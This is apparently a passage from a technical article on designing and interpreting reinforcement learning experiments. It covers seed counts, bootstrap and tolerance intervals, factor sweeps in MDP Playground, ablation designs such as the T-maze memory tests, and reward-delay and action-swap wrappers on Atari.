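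Rajan and colleagues trained DQN and Rainbow for 20,000 steps and A3C for 150,000, because A3C took longer to learn. This is reasonable for studying each agent's trend, but A3C's scores can't be compared with the others' as if all three had trained for equally long. When the training length is fixed, a low score on the hardest levels could mean that the agent cannot learn the task or that it needs more time. Running the hardest level for several times as long would help to distinguish these, and would take little compute on a toy task. Castro points to work on Atari in which the ranking of algorithms changed with the length of training, and argues that researchers should choose the length to fit their question.

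The experimenter then has to reduce each learning curve to a number. The final score shows what the agent can do after training. The area under the curve also reflects how quickly it learned, and dividing the area by the number of steps gives the average score over the whole run. Suppose one agent jumps from 0 to 100 after 5,000 steps and another after 15,000. After 20,000 steps they have the same final score, but their averages are 75 and 25. If training lasts 150,000 steps, the averages are about 97 and 90. The difference between the averages therefore depends heavily on when training stops.

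Rajan and colleagues score agents by the area under the training curve. This is sensible for measuring how much a factor slows learning, but exploratory moves also lower the score. Reporting the final score as well, with exploration switched off, would show whether the agent eventually caught up.

Before comparing levels, the experimenter has to correct for changes in the highest possible score. For a delay of d, the correction multiplies the score by 100/(100 − d), so a score of 69 at a delay of 8 becomes 75. For sequences of length n, Rajan and colleagues multiply by n, so an agent that collects 20 rewards at n = 3 gets a corrected score of 60. Multiplying by n enlarges the differences between runs as well as the average, since each extra reward at n = 3 adds three points instead of one. This accounts for part of the widening of error bars at longer sequence lengths.

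### How many seeds?

Two runs of the same algorithm on the same task can produce very different results, because the network starts from random weights and the agent's early moves determine what it sees next. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car. The most common final return was about −450, but some agents reached about −250, and the average of −425 wasn't typical of either group.

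Rare failures are the main reason to use many seeds. On PuddleWorld, another small standard task, about 5% of DQN runs did very badly. An experimenter who runs only a few seeds will probably miss these failures.

| Seeds | Chance of missing a failure that affects 5% of runs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

When all ten runs happen to go well, the average is too high and the spread looks small, so the experimenter is confident in a wrong estimate. Patterson and colleagues found that about 30 runs were enough to estimate the average in this case. They consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and warn that even 30 can be too few when the scores are very lopsided.

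Most papers show the uncertainty as a confidence interval around the average. Rajan and colleagues compute theirs with the bootstrap, which makes few assumptions about how the scores are distributed. Given 100 scores, a computer draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages forms the 95% interval. Because the bootstrap only resamples existing scores, it cannot account for kinds of failure that never occurred in the original runs.

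A confidence interval shows how well the experimenter knows the average, and it narrows as runs accumulate. It does not show how much individual agents differ, so for that Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval, a range built to contain a chosen share of all future agents, such as 90%. More runs make this range more accurate but do not shrink its width to zero.

Comparing many levels also raises the risk of a false alarm. Five bars allow ten pairwise comparisons. If the factor had no effect and each comparison carried a 5% risk of a false alarm, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of comparisons, so 0.05 becomes 0.005 and each bar gets a 99.5% interval. This makes the intervals about 43% wider when the averages are roughly normally distributed, and restoring their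 original width takes about twice as many seeds. An experimenter who only compares each non-zero level with zero has four comparisons and can use 0.0125.

Pairing the runs increases precision with less compute. Suppose four seeds score 90, 70, 80 and 60 without delay and 80, 61, 69 and 50 with it. Every seed's score drops by 9 to 11 points, a consistent effect that is hard to see when comparing the two groups because their scores overlap so much. Pairing works only if runs with the same seed share as much as possible, including the generated task and the starting states. Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend separate seeds for the agent and the environment. If one seed controls both, changing the network's size changes how many random numbers the agent uses at the start, so the two runs begin in different states.

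Rajan and colleagues repeated many of their experiments with another 100 seeds and got the same qualitative results. They also report that agents behaved similarly on differently generated versions of the task. The trends are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one transition table. But running more seeds doesn't address Patterson and colleagues' concern that randomly generated problems tend not to resemble the problems people care about.

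### Noise in the moves and noise in the rewards

Reward density made almost no difference to the scores of DQN, Rainbow and A3C, but all three scored gradually lower as Rajan and colleagues added transition noise or reward noise. Transition noise of 0.02, or one wrong move in fifty, clearly held the agents back. They still made progress when the reward noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the reward itself. Rajan and colleagues conclude that agents in training are more sensitive to transition noise than to reward noise.

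That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Transition noise is set as a probability and reward noise as a standard deviation, so there is no natural way to match their levels. Transition noise also lowers the best possible score, to about 75 at 2% noise and about 30 at 10%, while reward noise averages zero and leaves the maximum at 100. Rajan and colleagues do not correct for this, so part of the drop under transition noise would appear even if the agents had learned the task perfectly.

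A second test helps to separate what an agent has learned from how noise affects its training score. Rajan and colleagues ran policies learned under noise in a noise-free environment. Policies trained with transition noise did well there, so the agents had learned much more than their training scores suggested, but policies trained with reward noise did not do well. Rajan and colleagues suggest that errors from noisy transitions may cancel out over many updates while errors from noisy rewards do not, or that transition noise may help the agent explore.

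Much of the contrast has a simpler explanation. A policy that has stopped learning and acts only on the current state makes the same choices whether or not the rewards are noisy. Because the reward noise averages zero, removing it cannot change the policy's expected score. Removing transition noise can change it, because the maximum score rises back to 100. The noise-free test therefore suggests, unlike the training scores, that transition noise mostly lowers the agent's score, while reward noise interferes with what it learns.

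A rough calculation shows why large reward noise is a problem in a short run. Suppose an agent keeps a separate estimate of the average immediate reward for each of the eight actions in each of the six non-terminal states, and each estimate must have a standard error of 0.25. With a noise level of 1, the agent must try each action 16 times in each state, or 768 steps in total. With a noise level of 5, it must try each one 400 times, or 19,200 steps, which is nearly all of DQN's training. The exact numbers will differ for DQN because its neural network shares information between states and it reuses old experience, but the required data still grows with the square of the noise.

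Rajan and colleagues found similar patterns for noise, delay and sequence length in three agents that store their Q-values in a table, including ordinary Q-learning, so neural networks are not the sole cause of these trends.

### Delay and the spread between seeds

Delay lowered the average score of all three deep agents, but the averages don't show how much DQN's results varied. Without delay, DQN's 100 learning curves rose smoothly and stayed close together. With a delay of two steps, they spread out widely, though some agents still did well.

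Rajan and colleagues attribute this to the agent's incomplete information state. Given the task's structure, the effect may differ so much between seeds because an agent that happens to settle in the rewarding state early avoids the problem, while one that keeps moving credits the wrong actions and may never settle. If so, the scores at a delay of 2 should fall into two groups, and a histogram of the 100 final scores would be more informative than a bar with an interval.

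With such a wide spread, an experimenter could make DQN look immune to short delays by reporting five good seeds. Seeds can also greatly affect a published comparison. The 2018 paper that introduced SAC compared it with DDPG on HalfCheetah, using five runs. Patterson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 runs, following the paper's description, and found that SAC scored lower and varied more than reported. Some of the released code began with 10,000 steps of random moves, which the paper did not mention. Adding these steps brought SAC's average close to the published one, but the runs still varied more. The spread came closer to the published spread only when they kept the best five of the 30 seeds. This does not show that the SAC team selected its seeds, because five runs can agree by luck.

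Longer sequences lowered scores, as delay did, but more steeply. Agents may find sequences harder to remember than delays, but longer sequences also make rewards rarer for an agent that is still exploring, and the correction for the maximum score doesn't account for that. Separating these two explanations would require a sweep with a longer training run, or with the density adjusted to keep random success equally likely.

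### Circling a small target

In the continuous task, Rajan and colleagues varied the target radius for DDPG, TD3 and SAC. All three learned to reach the target, but their episodes lasted much longer when the radius was small, because the agents moved close to the target and then repeatedly stepped back and forth over it. Neither this behavior nor any other detour is visible in the total reward.

The recorded lengths may even understate the problem, since every episode stops after 100 steps. Patterson and colleagues found that a short limit can make an agent look much better than it is. On Mountain Car, the EQRC algorithm did much better, and varied much less, with a limit of 200 steps than with 10,000, because the short limit freed agents that had got stuck.

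Rajan and colleagues believe that the agents had too little experience close to the target to learn fine control. But exploration noise could produce the same behaviour. If an agent had learned exactly the right action, but training added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the action's two components, the agent would land within the default radius of 0.05 only about 12% of the time and would need around eight attempts on average. Running the trained policy without exploration noise would show which explanation is right. If the agent still circles the target, it has not learned fine control.

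### Sweeps on Synthetic Monitoring Environments

In 2026, Pleiss and colleagues applied the same one-factor design to PPO, SAC and TD3. Starting from the default task, they varied six factors separately: the number of state components, the number of action components, the interval between rewards, the minimum reward, the complexity of the optimal policy and the difficulty of surviving. They ran 10 seeds per setting and evaluated each agent 400 times during training, averaging five episodes each time.

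Among the agents, PPO performed best when rewards arrived at long intervals, but its performance dropped more when the environment withheld small rewards. SAC's performance declined least as the number of state and action components grew. TD3 did very well on simple tasks, but its performance declined fastest as components were added.

Pleiss and colleagues wanted to check that familiar agents behave as expected in the new testbed, and their results are best read as that check rather than as discoveries about the algorithms. They used the standard hyperparameters from the StableBaselines3 library for all tasks, so TD3's decline might reflect settings that suit small problems. They attribute PPO's strength with long intervals to generalized advantage estimation, which spreads credit over many steps, but did not run PPO without it. The charts show the median and the middle half of the runs,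 so if two of the ten seeds failed badly, the shaded band might not show it.

Pleiss and colleagues also tested the trained agents in states where some components lie outside the training range of 0 to 1. They compared the agents' actions with the optimal ones in 50,000 states, drawn from the training region and from five successive shells around it. In the outermost shell, at least one component lies 0.4 to 0.5 beyond this range.

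Across all the experiments, performance was on average 1.38% lower in the nearest shell than in the training region, and 5.10% lower in the outermost. These losses look small partly because the score is the similarity r rather than the reward, and a constant answer of 0.5 already scores about 0.75 in the training region. An agent that scores 0.95 there would drop to about 0.90 with a 5.10% loss. On the reward scale used for training, that is a fall from 0.8 to about 0.6, or a quarter of its reward.

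The losses also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.70 percentage points in the outermost shell. Agents that did better inside the training region tended to lose more outside it (correlation 0.66). This is partly expected, since an agent that has learned little has less performance to lose. Pleiss and colleagues add that, far from the training region, the optimal policy may itself choose actions at the limits of their range, so an agent whose actions are simply clipped to those limits could look better than it is.

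### What one factor at a time misses

All these sweeps start from one default setting and change one factor at a time, so they cannot show whether, for example, TD3's trouble with large action spaces gets worse when rewards are also delayed. To find out whether two factors interact in this way, with the effect of one depending on the level of the other, the experimenter has to vary them together.

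In the point-mass task, the action range and the time unit interact because the largest possible step is their product. Suppose the agent learns best when that step is 0.5. An experimenter who holds the time unit at 1 and varies the action range will find that 0.5 works best. Holding the action range at 1 and varying the time unit also gives 0.5. Both results are correct, but using the two values together gives a largest step of 0.25, half the best size.

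Rajan and colleagues varied both factors together for DDPG and found this inverse relationship, with the best action range shrinking as the time unit grew. They explain that large actions held for a long time can send the agent out of control and give it more possibilities to search. In this simplest version of the task, the relationship follows almost entirely from that multiplication, so it is weak evidence about DDPG in particular. If the action set the acceleration instead, a point starting from rest would cover ½ × action × time unit², so halving the time unit would require four times the action range to cover the same distance.

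Whether two factors interact can also depend on how the experimenter measures their effects. Suppose the agent scores 100 by default, 50 with delay, 50 with noise and 25 with both. Each factor halves the score whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction in proportional terms. There is one in points, because delay lowers the score by 50 without noise but only by 25 with it. Scores near zero make this problem worse, because they can't fall much further and every added difficulty appears harmless. An experimenter should therefore choose the scale beforehand and study combinations at moderate levels.

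Testing combinations of factors takes more compute than varying one factor at a time. With three factors at five levels each, varying one at a time takes 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 settings, while testing every combination takes 5³ = 125. The table compares four designs, assuming 35 seconds for a toy DQN run and four CPU days for an Atari run.

| Design | Settings | Toy task, 100 seeds | Atari game, 5 seeds |
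|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels of each factor, all combinations | 8 | 8 hours | 160 CPU days |
| One factor at a time, five levels | 13 | 13 hours | 260 CPU days |
| One factor at a time, plus all combinations of one pair | 29 | 28 hours | 580 CPU days |
| All combinations, five levels | 125 | 5 days | 2,500 CPU days |

Even the full design is practical to run on the toy task, particularly with several cores. Rajan and colleagues still cut the number of seeds from 100 to 10 when they varied two factors together, which makes the intervals about three times as wide. Ten seeds are enough to show a strong pattern, such as the one between action range and time unit, but variation between seeds could easily hide subtler interactions.

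The third design is a good compromise for most purposes. It shows the shape of each trend and adds only 16 settings to examine the pair that seems most likely to interact. The two-level design takes less compute and can detect an interaction between any pair, but it cannot show whether performance falls steadily or suddenly. Patterson and colleagues describe varying one hyperparameter and drawing the others at random for each run, a method that also works for factors. The resulting trend is averaged over many combinations of the other factors, so it is less likely to depend on an unusual default. However, the average can hide the fact that a factor helps in some settings and hurts in others.

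## From a drop in performance to a claim about an inductive bias

A sweep over reward delay can show that DQN's score falls as rewards arrive later, but not why. DQN may lack the history it needs to connect a late reward with the move that earned it. Its learning rate may be wrong for such erratic feedback, or its random moves may end too many episodes before a reward arrives. Any of these causes would lower the score, so the experimenter has to change the agent as well as the task to distinguish between them.

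### Two agents that differ in one component

A stronger design uses two agents that differ in only one component and trains each with the difficulty off and with it on. In the invented example below, one agent sees only the current observation and the other sees the last five. The delay is four steps and the best possible score is 100.

| Invented scores | No delay | Delay | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
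| Without history | 95 | 40 | 55 |
| With history | 94 | 85 | 9 |

Delay lowers the score of the agent without history by 55 points and the score of the agent with history by 9, so the lack of history accounts for 55 − 9 = 46 points of the first agent's drop. We couldn't calculate this from the scores under delay alone. If the agent without history had gone from 50 to 40 and the agent with history from 95 to 85, the agent with history would still score 45 points higher under delay. But both agents would have lost 10 points to the delay, so the lack of history would account for none of the drop.

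The figure of 46 combines four averages, so it is less certain than any one of them. If individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, five seeds per cell give a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 81, and 100 seeds narrow it to about 38 to 54. Five seeds would be enough to show that history helps in this example, but probably too few to detect a component that adds 10 points.

Changing only one thing is also hard. If each observation enters the network as eight numbers, one per state, an agent that sees five observations needs 40 inputs instead of 8. With 256 units in the first layer, this agent has 8,192 extra weights, and its advantage could come from the larger network rather than the history. A simple control is to give the other agent five copies of the current observation, which adds the same number of weights but no history.

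If missing history is the cause, the benefit should also depend on whether the agent's observations span the delay. With five observations, the agent can trace a reward back only four steps, so the benefit should shrink at a delay of 8 and return when the agent sees nine observations. A similar check is possible on the bsuite memory test, where the recurrent agent of Osband and colleagues failed beyond 30 steps, the length of its training window. Retraining it with a window of 60 would show whether the limit moves.

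A failed remedy is harder to interpret. The 32,768 possible histories outnumber the 20,000 steps in a DQN run, so an agent with the right history might still need more experience. The experimenter should train it longer before concluding that history was not the problem.

### One component at a time on Atari

In 2019, Hessel and colleagues applied a similar design to 57 Atari games to test whether agents could do without their hand-made conventions. They were partly inspired by AlphaZero, which DeepMind built by removing Go-specific knowledge from AlphaGo. AlphaZero played Go better than AlphaGo and could also learn chess and shogi.

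Their agent learned four things that Atari researchers usually fix by hand: how long to repeat each action, how much to discount later rewards, how to scale returns and how to summarise past frames. They then replaced one learned component at a time, keeping the other three. In most cases they tested both using the standard fixed setting and removing the component entirely.

Action repeats were tested on a ring of eleven states before they were tested on Atari. One action moves the agent forward and the other leaves it where it is. Staying put in the eleventh state earns 100 and ends the episode. The agent starts ten moves away, so it gets there in two choices if it has to repeat every action five times, but if it has to repeat them three times, it overshoots and needs seven choices and almost two laps. An agent that learned how long to repeat its actions found a suitable number quickly.

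On Atari, learned action repeats did almost as well as the standard four repeats. The agent without repeats kept up for the first 100 million frames but then levelled off, quite abruptly in many games. Hessel and colleagues suspect that repeating actions helps the agent explore.

Changing the number of repeats while keeping the discount factor fixed also changes how far ahead an agent looks, measured in frames. With a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is about 100 decisions, which is 100 frames if the agent chooses an action every frame but 400 if it repeats each action four times. In this experiment the agents could compensate because they learned their own discount factors.

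Hessel and colleagues then ran the fully adaptive agent, without retuning it, on 28 simulated control tasks and compared it with an agent that used all the usual Atari conventions. The adaptive agent did much better on average, and in aggregate it also beat an A3C agent that other researchers had tuned for those tasks. Because the comparison changed all the components at once, it cannot show which convention hurt performance.

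The tasks' rewards lie between 0 and 1, so clipping them to between −1 and 1 changes nothing and cannot explain the drop. In all but one task, the current observation is enough to recover the full state, so a lack of memory is unlikely to matter much. The most likely causes are therefore the fixed discount factor, the fixed action repeats and the lack of any rescaling of returns. Replacing these one at a time on the control tasks would show how much each contributes.

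### Separating memory from credit assignment

An agent that struggles with delayed rewards may have trouble remembering the past or working out which action led to the reward. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) set out to separate these abilities to explain why agents built on Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, had done well in reinforcement learning.

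They first defined a task's memory length as the number of recent observations needed to predict the next reward and observation as accurately as with the full history. An optimal policy needs no more memory than this. They defined the credit assignment length as the number of upcoming rewards that must be added up before the best action has a higher total than every alternative.

A reward delay in MDP Playground increases both lengths. The reward depends on a state from d steps ago, and for most of the episode a good move raises the reward only d steps later, so the credit assignment length is d + 1. A drop in performance under delay therefore cannot show which ability the agent lacks. Ni and colleagues analysed existing tasks and found that many meant to test one ability also tested the other.

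Their solution is two corridors, each ending in a junction with two exits. In the passive T-maze, the agent starts at the end opposite the junction, where a signal shows which exit is correct. It has to walk to the junction and take that exit on the last step. The agent is penalized as soon as it falls behind schedule, so it can easily learn to keep walking, and the only difficulty is remembering the signal.

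In the active T-maze, the signal is one step behind the starting point. Stepping back to read it brings no immediate reward, and an agent that heads straight for the junction receives no penalty. The detour helps only on the last step, when it raises the chance of choosing the right exit from one half to one. This version needs as much memory as the passive one, plus credit assignment over the whole episode.

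The two agents differed in how they handled history. One used an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a running summary at each step, and the other used a Transformer, which can access any earlier step directly. Both had 128 hidden units and used the same learning algorithm. Ni and colleagues tuned the number of layers for each agent and ran 10 seeds per setting.

| Task | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
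| Passive T-maze | Falters from length 250 | Solves lengths from 50 to 1,500 |
| Active T-maze | Fails at length 250 | Beats the LSTM around length 100, fails at 250 |

A Transformer that can remember a signal for 1,500 steps should be able to remember one for 250, so poor memory is an unlikely explanation for its failure in the active maze. Ni and colleagues conclude that Transformers improve memory but not long-term credit assignment. In their tests, adding layers helped at lengths up to about 100 but not at 250, and four layers did no better than two.

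The evidence against poor exploration as the explanation is weaker. Ni and colleagues point out that the agents' returns were above zero, which shows that they reached the junction. But an agent can reach the junction without ever trying the detour. Suppose an agent has come to prefer walking straight ahead and moves at random 1% of the time. Only a quarter of random moves go back toward the signal, so it would begin with the detour about once in 400 episodes. Training lasted at most 10 million steps, or 40,000 episodes of this length, which would include about 100 detours. The agent has no time to spare after a detour, so with random moves at that rate it would reach an exit on time after only about 15 of them. Counting how often the real agents visited the signal would show whether they had enough useful experience to learn from.

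Replacing an LSTM with a Transformer also changes more than memory, because training signals travel back through the two networks differently. In a picture-based memory task, about 30% of the LSTM runs at length 1,000 broke down numerically, and the charts leave those runs out. Beyond length 120 on that task, the Transformer succeeded only slightly more often than the LSTM, and both stayed close to the one-in-three success rate that an agent without memory can achieve. On robot tasks that required only a short memory, the LSTM agent usually learned faster. A Transformer's bias therefore helps with some memory problems but can slow learning when the agent needs to remember only a few steps.

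### Why shifted images were the hardest

Rajan and colleagues trained DQN, Rainbow and A3C on pictures of polygons and found that random shifts were harder for all three agents than resizing, rotating or flipping. This is surprising because one might expect convolutional networks to cope well with an object that moves around the image. When the researchers allowed only coarser shifts, DQN's performance improved. They suggest that the networks were partly memorising images, since shifting produced the most variants.

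The number of possible images gives this explanation some support. Each polygon fits in a circle with a radius of 20 pixels, inside an image 100 pixels wide, so its centre can take 61 positions in each direction, or 3,721 in all. With eight shapes, there are nearly 30,000 possible images, more than DQN's 20,000 training steps. If shifts come in multiples of 10 pixels, there are only 49 positions and 392 images, and each image appears about 50 times on average during training. Rotation produces far fewer variants, because a triangle looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees and a ten-sided polygon looks the same after a turn of 36 degrees.

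However, a network that was slowly learning to recognise the shapes would also do better with fewer variants. Rajan and colleagues scored the agents on the same positions they used for training, so their results are consistent with both slow learning and memorisation.

Coarse shifts may also be easier partly because they line up with the steps in which the network moves its convolutional filters. Many networks move their filters several pixels at a time, and the Atari network of Hessel and colleagues uses steps of five pixels in its first layer. Shifting an object by five pixels then moves the pattern of filter responses by one place, while shifting it by one pixel changes the responses themselves. Even when the responses only move, the later layers still have to learn that a triangle in one corner means the same as a triangle in another. Coarse shifts can also keep the polygon closer to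 the centre, since multiples of 20 pixels allow a shift of at most 20 in each direction instead of 30.

A better test of memorisation would use positions the agent has never seen. An experimenter could divide the 49 positions like the squares of a chessboard, train the agent on one colour and test it on the other with learning switched off. An agent that had memorised images would do well on the training positions and badly on the rest, while one that recognised shapes would do about equally well on both.

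The experimenter could test whether the network lacks a built-in invariance to position by comparing two convolutional agents, one with an added global pooling step that keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the image. If pooling barely changed the score for centred polygons but removed most of the drop for shifted ones, that would be good evidence that the network without it lacks this bias.

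In the early preprint of MDP Playground, Rajan and colleagues wrote that the platform had let them identify convolution as a good inductive bias for images. But every agent in their image experiments used convolution, so they had nothing to compare it with. A fair comparison would need a network that differs as little as possible from the convolutional one, such as one with filters of the same size but separate weights at each position. Each filter would still cover only a small region, but its weights would no longer be shared across the image. This change would also greatly increase the number of weights.

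### Random moves and rare rewards

When Rajan and colleagues made rewards rarer, only the bsuite DQN agent got worse, which they attributed to its ε-greedy exploration. Their explanation is plausible, but a calculation shows that random moves have only a small direct effect.

Osband and colleagues set their DQN agent to act at random 5% of the time. In the toy task, a random move has a one in four chance of ending the episode, however many states are rewarding, so early endings lower the score at every reward density. A random move is more likely to land on a reward when more states are rewarding. With 5% random moves, an agent that otherwise played perfectly would average about 55 points if one state were rewarding and about 57 if all six non-terminal states were. A much larger gap would have to come from what the agent learned, for instance because short episodes gave it fewer chances to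 find the rewarding state.

DQN normally explores by making random moves at a rate ε, yet reward density barely changed the scores of the DQN agent in Rajan and colleagues' main experiments, which used a different library. The value of ε or some other setting may therefore matter. An experimenter could test the explanation by varying both reward density and ε in the same agent, then repeating the runs without terminal states. Testing the trained agents with ε set to zero would also show whether rare rewards had impaired their learning or only lowered their scores during training.

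Comparing DQN with agents that explore differently is weaker evidence, because those agents usually differ in other ways too. Bootstrapped DQN is a closer match. It trains several value networks and uses their disagreement to guide exploration. Osband and colleagues found that it performed much like DQN across most of bsuite but far better on the exploration tasks. This is good evidence that the difference comes from exploration, since a generally better learner should have improved on the other tasks too.

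### A fault in Rainbow's exploration

On the image task, Rajan and colleagues also noticed that DQN did well while Rainbow did poorly. These scores alone did not show whether one of Rainbow's additions to DQN was unsuited to images, so they switched off four of the additions in turn: noisy networks, double Q-learning, duelling networks and prioritised replay. Switching off noisy networks, which add adjustable random noise to the weights so that the agent explores, improved the score significantly.

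They then repeated this on the Atari game Beam Rider, in shortened runs of 3 million steps, and found the same improvement. They concluded that the noisy networks in that development version of the Ray library were broken.

The comparison locates the problem but does not prove that the code was wrong. Too much noise at the start of training could produce the same result, and so could correctly implemented noisy networks that were poorly suited to these tasks. An agent without noisy weights also needs another way to explore, so the comparison is between two exploration methods. Reading the code, or running a second implementation with the same settings, would distinguish a bug from a poor setting. Either way, Rainbow's low score in that version of Ray was not evidence against the published idea of noisy networks.

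### An untested explanation for PPO

Pleiss and colleagues attributed PPO's tolerance of long intervals between rewards to generalized advantage estimation, the method PPO uses to estimate how good its actions are, but did not test that component separately.

The method adds up a series of prediction errors, each of which measures how much better or worse one step turned out than the critic expected:

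advantage = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

Here δ₀ is the error for the current step, δ₁ the error for the next one, and so on. The setting λ (lambda) determines how much later errors count. With the common values γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an error ten steps later still has a weight of 0.54. With λ = 0, only the current error counts, and a late reward influences earlier steps only gradually, through the critic's estimates.

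An experimenter could therefore easily test this explanation by running PPO at both values of λ, with rewards every step and every ten steps. If Pleiss and colleagues are right, long intervals should hurt PPO much more when λ is 0. Other explanations are possible because PPO differs from SAC and TD3 in several ways. For example, PPO learns only from recent experience, while SAC and TD3 reuse old steps. A second test would be to give TD3 a learning target that spans several steps, which should help it cope with long intervals if the explanation is right.

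### Tuning, network size, exploration and bugs

Even a well-matched comparison can mislead if one agent has better settings than the other. When Osband and colleagues compared three optimisers, the procedures that update a network's weights, they tried three learning rates for each. Plain gradient descent did best at 0.01, while RMSProp and Adam did best at 0.001. Using 0.001 for all three would have disadvantaged plain gradient descent.

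But their tuning used only bsuite's basic tasks, and plain gradient descent did particularly badly when the size of the rewards varied. Since larger rewards produce larger updates, a different learning rate might have reduced that deficit. To rule out tuning as an explanation, an experimenter should tune both agents with and without the difficulty, and give each the same number of attempts.

Network size is a common confounder because many components add weights. Osband and colleagues varied the number of networks in Bootstrapped DQN from 1 to 30. With fewer than ten, the agent could not solve the large deep sea exploration tasks. Larger ensembles solved them reliably, though 30 networks were little better than ten. This pattern suggests that disagreement between networks helps exploration, but ten networks also have about ten times as many weights as one. A single network with the same total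 number of weights would be a useful control, but it would need its own tuning, since one poor DQN setting made larger networks look worse in Rajan and colleagues' experiments.

Exploration is harder to hold constant because an agent's choices determine what it learns from. An experimenter can address this by training both agents on the same recorded steps. In the invented example about history, 20,000 random steps would cover each of the 48 combinations of non-terminal state and action about 400 times. The steps should come from a version of the task without terminal states, because random episodes otherwise last only four steps on average and most of the delayed rewards would never arrive. If the agent with history still learned a better policy from the same data, differences in exploration could not be the reason.

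Bugs can resemble any of these problems. Rajan and colleagues could not use the older version of Ray for their continuous tasks, partly because its DDPG agent did not work. Anyone who had run a sweep with that agent might have blamed its low scores on the task. The easiest safeguard is to run every agent on the default task first, where the best possible score is known, and to investigate any that fall far short before adding a difficulty. This check can miss bugs that affect only image inputs or long histories. If a result is surprising, the comparison is worth repeating with a second implementation.

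## Putting the same difficulty into Atari and MuJoCo

To test whether delayed rewards hurt DQN in a real game as they do in a toy task, an experimenter can use a wrapper to delay the rewards without rewriting the game. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the Gymnasium library, lists three common uses for wrappers: changing the agent's actions before they reach the environment, changing the observations it returns, and changing the rewards.

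MDP Playground has wrappers for delay, transition noise, reward noise, irrelevant features, action range and time unit. They have the same names as factors in the toy tasks, but several work differently because the experimenter has no table of Qbert's states and doesn't know the best possible score.

### The tasks and the runs

Rajan and colleagues used these wrappers on four Atari games and three MuJoCo tasks, with five seeds per setting.

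| Tasks | Agents | Training steps | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, Breakout, Qbert, Space Invaders | DQN, Rainbow, A3C | 10 million | Delay, transition noise, reward noise |
| HalfCheetah | DDPG, TD3, SAC | 3 million | Action range, time unit, irrelevant features (SAC only) |
| Pusher, Reacher | DDPG, TD3, SAC | 500,000 | Action range, time unit |

Beam Rider and Space Invaders are shooting games. In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target, and in Pusher, a larger arm has to push an object to a target.

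With five levels of each factor, the Atari part requires about 900 runs of four CPU days each. The total is 3,600 CPU days, which explains why there are only five seeds.

Rajan and colleagues retuned the agents for these tasks and used a newer version of the Ray library than in the discrete toy runs, so a difference between the toy and Atari results could come from the tuning or the software as well as from the games. However, the continuous toy runs and the MuJoCo runs used the same version of Ray.

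### Delayed rewards

Like the toy task, the delay wrapper holds back each reward for a set number of steps. When an episode ends, the toy task discards any outstanding rewards, and the experimenter corrects the scores afterwards. That correction is impossible in Qbert, so the wrapper delivers all outstanding rewards on the last step, and the same play gets the same total reward at every delay.

This keeps the scores comparable but makes the last reward misleading. If the agent scored on three of its last eight steps, a delay of 8 moves all three rewards to the final step, so the agent's last action gets the credit. Rajan and colleagues avoided this in the toy tasks, where rewards are so frequent that moving the remaining ones to the final step would have badly distorted the agent's stored experience. On Atari, Ray also reduces every positive reward to 1 by default, after the wrapper has acted.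 If those three rewards were worth 1 each, the agent would learn from a final reward of 1 instead of 3.

The delays on Atari were 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, according to the early preprint by Rajan and colleagues. Each step lasts four frames, so the longest delay is about half a second of play. On average, delay lowered scores most in Qbert, followed by Beam Rider, Space Invaders and Breakout, where scores often did not drop at all. The largest single drop was Rainbow's on Qbert.

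Rajan and colleagues suggest that Breakout already has long delays and Qbert has very short ones. This is plausible because the ball in Breakout has to travel from the paddle to the bricks before the player scores, while a hop onto a new cube in Qbert scores at once. If the built-in delay were 20 steps in Breakout and 1 step in Qbert, adding 8 steps would make Breakout's delay 40% longer and Qbert's nine times as long.

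However, they based this explanation on watching the games and did not measure the delays. They consider it very hard to tell how much delay a complex environment already has, and the wrapper can only add more. A sweep labelled 0 to 8 therefore starts from an unknown delay that differs between games and probably between moments in the same game.

A rough measurement may still be possible, because the Atari emulator can save and restore a position. An experimenter could let a trained agent play on from a saved position, then restore it, change one action, let the agent play on again, and record how long the two scores take to differ. Repeating this from many positions would give a typical delay for each game. The experimenter could then predict in which of several new games added delay would lower the agent's score most. This would be a much better test than explaining the order of four games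 afterwards.

Rajan and colleagues also point out that many learning curves with added delay look just like ordinary Atari curves, and take this as evidence that the games already contain delays. This evidence is weak, because the curves would also look the same if an extra half-second of delay had little effect.

Short delays may also be easier on Atari because of what the agents observe. In the toy task, the agent sees only the current state, so even a one-step delay hides the cause of a reward. Atari agents usually receive the last four observations, enough to trace a reward back about three steps. Their input would therefore still include the cause after a delay of 1 or 2 steps, but not after 4 or 8.

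### Swapped actions

In the toy task, transition noise sends the agent to a wrong state. The Atari wrapper cannot do this because it has no list of possible next states. Instead, with a set probability, it sends the game a different action from the one the agent chose.

The same noise level usually does less harm in a game than in the toy task. A wrong transition in the toy task has a two in seven chance of ending the episode, whereas a wrong joystick position for a fifteenth of a second is often easy to correct. Some swaps change nothing. In Castro's example, the shooting game Phoenix, left, up-left and down-left all have the same effect. If the agent chooses left from the full set of 18 actions and the wrapper picks evenly among the other 17, about 12% of the swaps make no difference. Most libraries remove such duplicates by default, which leaves 8 actions in Phoenix, so this setting slightly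 changes how much noise the agent experiences.

Rajan and colleagues found that transition noise lowered average scores for all three agents on Atari, by amounts that varied between games. As they added more noise, the learning curves became smoother, because the agents' play came closer to random.

Noise sometimes helped, as when Rainbow played Space Invaders. Rajan and colleagues explain that a little transition noise is almost the same as ε-greedy exploration, so it can help an agent that explores too little. The fault they found in Rainbow's noisy networks makes this plausible.

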